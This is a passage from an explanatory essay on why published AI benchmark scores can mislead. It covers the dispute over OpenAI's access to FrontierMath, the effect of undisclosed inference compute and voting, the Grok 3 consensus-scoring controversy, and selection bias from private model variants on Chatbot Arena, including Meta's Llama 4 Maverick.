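All this led people to suspect that OpenAI's access had helped o3's score. The crudest way would have been to train the model on the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to do this. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which it was still preparing.

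Critics pointed out that outsiders had no way to check such a promise. Even without training on the problems, a company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can keep the training methods and prompts that raise its score, and the promise did not rule this out. One mathematician who contributed problems thought OpenAI was probably doing this, at least indirectly. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. It had little time to do so, since only six weeks passed between the benchmark's launch and the o3 announcement, though it may have received problems before the launch.

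Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, so if the released o3 or o3-mini had memorised them, Epoch AI's scores would have been high too. Leaked answers could explain the gap only if OpenAI trained its internal version, but not the public one, on the solutions. This is conceivable, because OpenAI trained o3-preview, and apparently not the released o3, on ARC puzzles. But there is no evidence that OpenAI did the same with FrontierMath, and it had promised not to train on the solutions.

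### What did the held-out problems show?

A model that has benefited from leaked solutions should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI hasn't seen. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several later OpenAI models. Some of the results cover Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025, also with OpenAI's funding. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems.

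The figures for the last two models come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has solutions | Solved in held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
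| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The three results are not independent, because they use the same 48 problems. The held-out problems may also be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from leaked solutions.

On Tiers 1–3 the difference goes the other way, with a higher score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. The difference is not statistically significant, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage on those problems to an advantage of about 25 points. This held-out set is also less strict than Tier 4's, because OpenAI has the text of its 53 problems and could in principle have worked out the answers.

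The results make large-scale memorisation unlikely for these later models, but they are only indirect evidence about o3-preview, for which no held-out score seems to exist. If Epoch AI had finished the held-out set before December 2024 and run o3-preview on it, the result would have been better evidence than all the later argument about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI's ownership of the questions removed the usual reason for trusting a score on secret questions, which is that the company being tested can't see them, but it didn't make the 25% false.

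### What would an accurate 25% mean?

Glazer was shocked by the December score and expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Matolcsi (2025) reports being just as alarmed at first, then trying o3-mini when it came out. It solved none of the recent olympiad problems that Matolcsi, a former silver medallist, gave it. On a Hungarian school competition it did about as well as the country's best 13- or 14-year-olds. One problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once so that the lengths of its jumps also include every positive integer exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils aged about 14 or 15 solved it that month, but o3-mini failed every time Matolcsi tried it.

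Matolcsi thinks this is because FrontierMath needs answers a program can check, while olympiads ask for proofs. People who set competitions with numerical answers find it surprisingly hard to write questions that need a new idea. FrontierMath was meant to include such questions, but Matolcsi suspects that many of its problems are routine for a model with knowledge of the field. Some can also be guessed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Jay Pantone with valid answers, but both used numerical shortcuts that Pantone hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have avoided much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 paper that the person who wrote the problem didn't know about.

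Uneven difficulty makes a score hard to interpret even if every point is deserved. On a test of 100 problems, 30 might be routine calculations for anyone who knows the field, while 70 need real invention. A model that solves all the routine problems and nothing else scores 30%. So does a model that solves 9 routine problems and 21 of the others, though it is far better at mathematics. Readers who can see the problems can tell the two models apart. If the test is secret, readers have only the score, and they can't tell whether a later rise to 60% reflects slightly more of the same ability or the beginning of a new one.

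This argument has two limits. Matolcsi used the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, and accepted that OpenAI's internal set-up might have done better on proofs as well. Glazer's account of the long reasoning makes that more plausible. Matolcsi also thought FrontierMath could still rank models tested in the same way. The 25% was therefore some evidence that o3 was better at mathematics than its predecessors, but weak evidence of how good it was.

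Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Matolcsi noticed within five minutes that one of the few public sample problems made no sense as written, though it had been online for four months. Its author replied that models seemed to have understood what was meant. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, put the known rate of uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. The true rate was much higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

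OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was useful because its own testing found more errors than expected before Epoch AI began its audit. But those errors also mean that both scores for o3 came from a flawed test, on which a correct solution could be marked wrong. The old errors could also help detect leaked solutions, because a model that kept giving the wrong answers in the answer key would very likely have trained on it.

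Glazer came to doubt that the secrecy was worth the trouble and suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing all the models on them at once, and then publishing the problems.

### FrontierMath in 2026

Released models have since scored well above the disputed 25%. As of October 2025, the best single run in Epoch AI's own tests of Tiers 1–3 had scored 29%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in 2026.

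Scores on Tier 4 rose even faster. The best was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, as henry reports. Claude's result matters for the ownership dispute because Anthropic lacks OpenAI's access to the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of that name. The more exact figure is 97.6%, which would be 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

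GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. It was another of Pantone's problems, and this time the model's solution was close to the one Pantone had in mind. Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), one of FrontierMath's successors, tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, in a form that a computer can check. Because announced results often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, every model works alone in the same published scaffold with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

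## How far can undisclosed compute move a score?

OpenAI's two scores for o3 on FrontierMath suggest that test conditions alone can more than double a result, but on other tests, using a hundred times more compute barely changes the score. The effect depends on how the system uses the compute and whether it has a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model write more before it answers. Within a single attempt, the model tries different approaches, checks its steps, and determines when to stop. This doesn't help if the model builds on an early mistake or lacks a fact it can't work out by reasoning. If the attempt hits a limit on tokens or time, a low score may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

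McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how inference compute affects scores for the UK's AI Security Institute. They took six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and gave them much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. When a transcript grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers and earned the point if any of them was correct.

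The table shows the average gains in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers split the largest budget evenly among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many subjects, SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and HealthBench scores medical answers against doctors' criteria.

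| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Further gain from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

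The two programming benchmarks show small gains from a larger budget partly because testers already allow a large one. The FrontierMath figures are rough because they rest on only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Some of the gain on every benchmark comes from extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which nobody can do for a customer with a real question.

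Newer models generally made better use of large compute budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. An unreleased model is usually newer than any public one, so undisclosed compute might raise its score by more than tests of public models would suggest.

Results on security tasks are less consistent. All ten models that the institute tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that most models stopped improving on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 scored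 highest on a test of defensive security work and cost less to run than some of the models it beat.

### One right answer among many samples

A system can also attempt the same question many times. If each sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that all k of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

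According to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), researchers introduced this measure, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, in 2021 for programs written by AI. If a model is right once in 20 attempts on average, its chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%.

To turn that 96% into a score, the system has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy when a program can check the work, so extra samples help most on those problems. For example, a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a system can generate 64 attempts and submit one that passes.

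*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can raise a score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. However, a problem counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the tests used for marking, so a programmer who doesn't already have good tests would benefit less.

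Several attempts by one model can cost less than a single attempt by another. In the same study, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Someone who saw only the two scores might well conclude that DeepSeek had the stronger model.

The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose a model always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the rest. Its average is 50% with either one sample or ten, but putting p = 0.5 into the formula for ten samples gives 99.9%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using a benchmark's average in this way can only overestimate the result.

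### Consensus voting

When no program can check the answers, a system can instead use consensus voting, which selects the most common answer. A model that is right once in 20 attempts will produce about three right answers in 64 samples. If it gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer gets about 19 votes and is selected. More samples make this outcome more certain, even though the right answer is almost always among them.

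With enough samples, the score under consensus voting settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick measured this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting over about 64 samples raised the score to 45%, and adding more samples hardly changed it. At least one of 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems.

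The model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong. Its wrong answers on those problems were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common.

Brown and colleagues found a similar ceiling with a larger Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But accuracy using the methods they tried for choosing an answer, including voting, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can lower a score as samples increase, because the model loses the points it sometimes got by luck on hard questions.

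So it matters a great deal whether a company took one sample or 64, and probably much less whether it took 64 or 1,024.

### The dispute over Grok 3

The use of voting in benchmark scores was publicly disputed in February 2025. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI's launch post for a model still in training, reported 93.3% on that year's AIME at "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Its charts showed such scores beside single-sample scores for rival models.

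Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected that the comparison used a score of 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort. With one sample, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%, both below o3-mini. Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, though Tech Edition (2025) notes that those charts had mostly compared OpenAI's own models with one another. An independent researcher then drew a chart with nearly every model at cons@64.

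Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score but only about 9 to Grok 3 mini's, which rose to 90.8%. As a result, Grok 3 mini led with one sample but trailed with 64. Grok 3's wrong answers probably varied more from sample to sample, which makes them easier to outvote. Because the gain differs between models, no standard adjustment can convert a cons@64 score into a single-sample one.

xAI had named its method in the post, so the fault was in the comparison and not in secrecy. Nor was its claim to a strong model baseless. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench without the extra compute. The AIME is also a short exam, with 30 questions across its two papers, and the nine-point gap between Grok 3 and o3-mini is worth fewer than three of them.

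### Best-of-n with a judge

In best-of-n, a good judge can pick out a right answer that appears only once, which a majority vote would miss, but a judge with the same weaknesses as the model may prefer the same confident mistake.

Even a fairly accurate judge makes errors that limit how much extra samples can raise a score. Suppose the model is right in 5% of samples, and the judge approves every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it approves 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones. If the system picks at random from the approved answers, it is right 34% of the time (50 ÷ 145), and drawing a million samples would not raise that rate. If the judge approved only 1% of wrong answers, the system would be right 84% of the time.

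The problem gets worse as questions get harder, because there are fewer right answers and more wrong ones that might be accepted. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites the same pattern in programming, where some faulty code passes the available tests. Less accurate models produced more of these false passes, which capped the gains from resampling even with unlimited compute.

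Judges may have improved since Brown and colleagues' experiments. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model choosing among submissions recovered much of the score lost when not every correct submission counted, at least on some benchmarks.

### Parallel agents and tools

Parallel agents are copies of a model that work at the same time. They may each attempt the whole problem or divide it up, and then one agent or a judge combines the results. This method fails if the agents all make the same mistake, or if the agent or judge combining the results discards the right answer.

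Splitting compute among several agents also fails if each gets too little to finish. At the largest FrontierMath budget, the three newest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though they got the point if any attempt was right. A system that had to choose one answer would presumably have done even worse.

Tools let a model run code, search the web or examine an image more closely. The model decides when to use them and still writes the final answer, so they help only if it uses them well. A search tool can also inflate a score by finding the answers online. xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% with tools and parallel agents. The parallel version costs $300 a month, ten times as much as the ordinary one, according to Scientific American.

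Tools can raise a score by more than the difference between two generations of model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public in April 2026, includes scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and other controls in screenshots of professional software. Mythos Preview scored 79.5% without tools and 92.8% with them. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% and 83.1%. If Anthropic hadn't said which scores used tools, a reader could have compared Mythos Preview's 79.5% with Opus 4.6's 83.1% and concluded that the older model was better.

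### More time on Terminal-Bench

The same system card reports two scores for Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Under the benchmark's normal time limits, the model averaged 82% over five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Anthropic then raised the limits to four hours, about four times the usual allowance, and the score rose to 92.1%, equivalent to about nine more tasks.

Besides allowing more time in the second run, Anthropic used the latest corrections from version 2.1 of the benchmark, which dealt with ambiguous instructions and with resource limits that stopped models from trying some solutions. Because both changes were made at once, comparing the two runs doesn't show how much each affected the score. Running the corrected tasks under the old time limits would have shown this.

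The higher score from a longer time limit measures something different from the standard benchmark, so it doesn't belong beside other models' standard scores. The case for longer limits is still reasonable, because a fixed limit in minutes penalises a model that runs on slow servers, even if its work is just as good, and a company can choose faster servers for its own test.

When Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 under both sets of conditions, the model's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, and Mythos Preview's lead grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4 on the original version, using a specialised scaffold, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead there to 6.9 points. Mythos Preview led in all three comparisons, but its largest lead was more than twice its smallest. Even the second run wasn't an exact match, because Anthropic tested the two models in different scaffolds.

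### What can an outsider work out?

Companies sometimes publish the number of samples, the tokens, the time or the cost. Each reveals something different.

If a company publishes a pass@k score, an outsider can work out a range for the single-sample score. For example, o3-mini scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries at each problem. Its single-sample score would be 2.8% if every problem were equally hard for it (1 − 0.972^8 ≈ 0.20), and 20% if it always solved the same fifth of the problems. The true score must lie between the two, and only the company's records can narrow the range. An outsider can infer even less from a cons@64 score unless the company prints the single-sample score next to it.

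Dividing the total number of tokens by the number of questions and samples gives the average length of an attempt, as with o3-preview, but not the computation used, because a larger model does more computation per token. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with 226,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% with 1.11 million. Mythos Preview used less computation per task only if each of its tokens took less than 4.9 times as much computation as each of Opus 4.6's.

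A time limit restricts how long one line of reasoning can be, but not how many can run at once. A model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 720,000 in four hours, and a hundred copies running in parallel can produce 72 million.

If the token price is public, the cost of a run gives a rough token count. Comparing the costs of two runs can also show a scaffold's effect. In 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. According to R&D World, the standard run cost $26,098, and a run using an OpenAI program to manage the model's context cost $18,817, or 28% less. But a customer's price includes the seller's profit, and a hidden model may have no price.

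Current announcements often give only some details about the compute used. Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* labels scores by reasoning effort and lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. It doesn't give the number of tokens used per task, so a reader can't calculate from that page what any score cost to produce.

When a company doesn't disclose how much compute it used, the best rough guide to the effect on its score is how much public models gain from extra compute on the same benchmark. The set-up could account for 10 or 20 points of a surprising score on Humanity's Last Exam. Extra tokens beyond the usual budget are much less likely to explain a surprising score on SWE-Bench Pro.

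### Does it matter if the score was expensive?

Defenders of preview results can argue that an expensive score still shows what the company can do. The company may be willing to spend thousands of dollars on an important problem, even if it would never offer the public a service that runs the model that way. And if costs fall quickly, the same result will soon be cheap to reproduce.

This reply works only if the system chose its own answer or had a checker that would also be available in real use. If a question counts as solved whenever any of 64 samples matches the answer key, the company may have no way to identify the correct sample on a new problem, however much it spends.

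How quickly costs fall depends on how they are measured. Epoch AI found that the price per token of a model with a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. But newer models tend to generate more tokens, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the price of running the whole benchmark instead. For the models that offered the best value between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

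Some of the fall in prices came from competition between sellers, which doesn't change what a company spends on its own tests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes their estimate for GPQA-Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and puts the gain from cheaper hardware at about 1.3-fold. Together, these gains imply that the underlying cost falls about fourfold a year.

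*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a rate at the fast end, equivalent to a 64-fold drop per year on two programming tests.

The table applies these rates to a cons@64 score, which costs 64 times as much as a single sample. It shows how long that cost would take to fall to the price of one sample at the time of the preview.

| Measure | Fall per year | Time for a 64-fold fall |
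|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed score on two programming tests | 64-fold | 1 year |
| Token price of GPT-4's science score | 40-fold | 1.1 years |
| Price of running a whole benchmark | 5- to 10-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 years |
| Better algorithms and hardware only | about 4-fold | about 3 years |

The last estimate is very uncertain. The interval for algorithms alone would allow anything from two to six years.

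Companies have clearly made their models more efficient as well as cutting prices. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarises Epoch AI's work, compares two models that both scored about 27% on the same university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort needed 5 million that December.

The price of reaching o3-preview's best ARC-AGI-1 score fell even faster than most of these rates, by about 390-fold in a year on ARC Prize's final estimate. One reason is that taking 1,024 samples was a wasteful way to gain points, so a better model could avoid nearly all of the expense. By October 2026, ARC Prize had reported 89.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and 94.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Training on similar puzzles probably helped, so the price of the score may have fallen faster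 than the price of the ability the score was meant to measure.

The reply therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about the future. When a system earns an expensive score without access to the answers, outsiders can usually afford the same performance one to three years later. But the best performance available at any moment may still be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, and that about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues more hopefully that the burden at any given level of ability is temporary, because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper.

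The reply is weakest when it is used to claim that one company is ahead of another. If two companies have equally good models and one uses 64 times as much compute on each question, it may publish a score 16 points higher, as Grok 3's results show. Its rival could close that gap within days by running its own model 64 times on each question.

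## How does choosing which results to publish bias them?

A company can run many tests and publish only the best results, which raises its published scores without improving the model. Each score may be accurate, but the published scores will be too high on average, and readers who don't know what the company left out can't tell by how much.

### Four choices behind a published score

Apart from deciding whether to announce a result at all, a company makes four choices that can bias it:

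- Which variant of the model to show. Developers often finish training with several candidate versions that do well on different tests. If a company tests them all and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck.
- Which benchmarks to report. A company can leave out the tests on which its model did badly.
- Which settings to use for its own model and for its rivals. xAI did this when it set Grok 3's cons@64 scores beside its rivals' single-sample ones.
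- Which attempts to count. A company may publish its best run instead of its average, or announce an open problem that its model solved without saying how many others the model failed to solve.

Choosing which benchmark results to publish can create an apparent lead where none exists. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and the errors are independent. Each model will score higher on about ten tests by chance. If one company publishes only the ten tests its model won, the table will show that model ahead on every test, by an average of 3.4 points.

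When a company reports only its model's best-scoring settings, the score reflects both luck and real gains. In Epoch AI's tests of gpt-oss, average GPQA-Diamond scores differed by up to six points between settings. A company that reported the best of those settings for its own model and a middling one for an identical rival model would show a lead of about three points. Some of that lead might be repeatable, because one prompt may suit the model better, but the rival model would probably have gained from the same search for better settings.

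### Picking the best of k equal variants

The bias from choosing a variant is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company has k variants that are all equally good. Each has the same true accuracy μ, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar questions. Its score on an actual test is μ plus some luck, and the standard deviation of that luck is the standard error σ. If the variants' luck is independent and roughly follows a normal distribution, the best of the k scores exceeds μ on average by

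excess = σ × e(k)

where e(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For k = 27 it is 2.00. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The best of 27 such models will score about 60% on average, although none of them is better than 50%.

Real variants are not independent. They share most of their training, so they tend to get the same questions right, and a test that happens to suit one suits the others. We can split each variant's luck into a part F that all of them share and a part ε that belongs to that variant alone:

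score = μ + σ × (√ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × ε)

Here ρ is the correlation between two variants' scores. F is the same for every variant, so it can't affect which one comes top. Only the ε part benefits from the choice, and the expected excess falls to

excess = σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(k)

The table applies this to the 100-question test.

| Variants tested | e(k) | Excess if ρ = 0 | Excess if ρ = 0.56 | Excess if ρ = 0.9 |
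|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 5.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 points | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 8.3 points | 4.0 points |

Most of the gain from publishing only the best variant's score comes from the first ten variants. The length of the test matters more than the number of variants, because the random error in each score (σ) shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. On 10,000 questions, the best of 27 independent variants gains only 1 point.

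If the variants a company tests differ in true ability, the top scorer will also tend to be a better model, so part of its lead is real. When ability and luck cause equal variation in the scores, on average half of the top scorer's lead over the average variant comes from ability and half from luck. A second test on new questions can separate the two, because only the part due to ability should persist.

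### The 27 private versions of Llama 4

The figure of 27 comes from a real case in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

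Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of those models unusually rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under false names, with no obligation to publish the results. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 variants from Meta, all in the month before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

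Nobody outside the companies and the site knew how these variants had scored, so the team ran an experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different late-stage versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

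The margin of error on each small-model rating was about 21 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary luck. The experiment shows that a company allowed to keep only the higher rating would have gained from that luck. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

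The estimates from simulation are less convincing. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. By the formula above, the variants' ratings would need standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, respectively. The estimated gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, and the team had no data on that for Meta's models.

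LMArena, which runs the site, makes the same objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It calls the spread in the simulation arbitrary and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14 points.

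LMArena also argues that the bias fades, because users keep voting after a model's release and the new votes don't favour the lucky variant. If a rating weighs all votes equally, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones halves the bias, and adding 27,000 cuts it to a tenth. This is a good defence of the leaderboard in the long run but a poor one of the launch-day rating, which companies quote in their announcements. LMArena has partly conceded this by promising to mark a model's rating as provisional until it gets 2,000 new votes, if its maker tested more than ten variants at once.

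The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues think only favoured companies knew that they could test many variants. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many as the site can handle, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. LMArena had said earlier that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, an answer Willison found disappointing because it does not address the cherry-picking. A company can still use the scores to choose which model to release, and the public never sees the other scores.

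Private testing may give a company more than extra chances at a lucky score. A company that tests more variants also collects more of the public's prompts, and it can train on them. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it had three variants on the site instead of one. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

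According to LMArena, any large gain must come from a substantially better model, and the purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model. But "better" here means that voters prefer the model's answers, and Meta's launch showed that this can differ from what readers think a high rating means.

### The Maverick that Meta didn't release

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That put Maverick second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*. Meta also released a model called Llama 4 Maverick for download that day, but testers found that it was not the version in the ranking, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

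Meta had tuned the ranked version to appeal to human judges. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the ranking. The downloadable version stood 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

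Luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 13 points by luck, and in Cohere's experiment only four other models fell within a 17-point gap. The tuning probably caused most of the drop. The low rank doesn't mean the released model was bad. The Decoder noted that the differences between ratings were often marginal and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. On the ECI index, the released model ranked 15th of 101 at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

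Meta had labelled the rated version as experimental, so a careful reader had some warning. But Meta cited the rating in a sentence about Maverick's performance relative to its cost, and customers couldn't get that performance from the released model.

As he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account fits what happened on the Arena, but it is weaker evidence than an admission of manipulation, which is how Branford and Kraft (2026) treat it in *The Benchmark Trap*. LeCun had recently said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms.

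Reporting the best variant's score on each benchmark inflates a table of results much more than reporting one variant's scores on all of them. Suppose a company has five equally good variants and nine benchmarks with equal, independent errors. If it picks the variant with the best average, that average is too high by 1.16 ÷ √9, or about 0.4 standard errors of a single benchmark. If it picks the best variant separately for each benchmark, every score is too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, and no single variant got all of the reported scores.

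### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried or how similar they were, so they can't subtract the bias from a lead on a leaderboard. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants the company could have tried before the published lead stopped being statistically significant.

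The largest tolerable number of variants depends on the correlation between them, so it is plotted as a curve against the assumed correlation. The calculation takes the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, and finds how often the best variant would still show a lead as large as the published one.

The formula is simplest when a variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's. Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error. The chance that the best of k variants shows a lead larger than z is

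P = average over G of [1 − Φ((z − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

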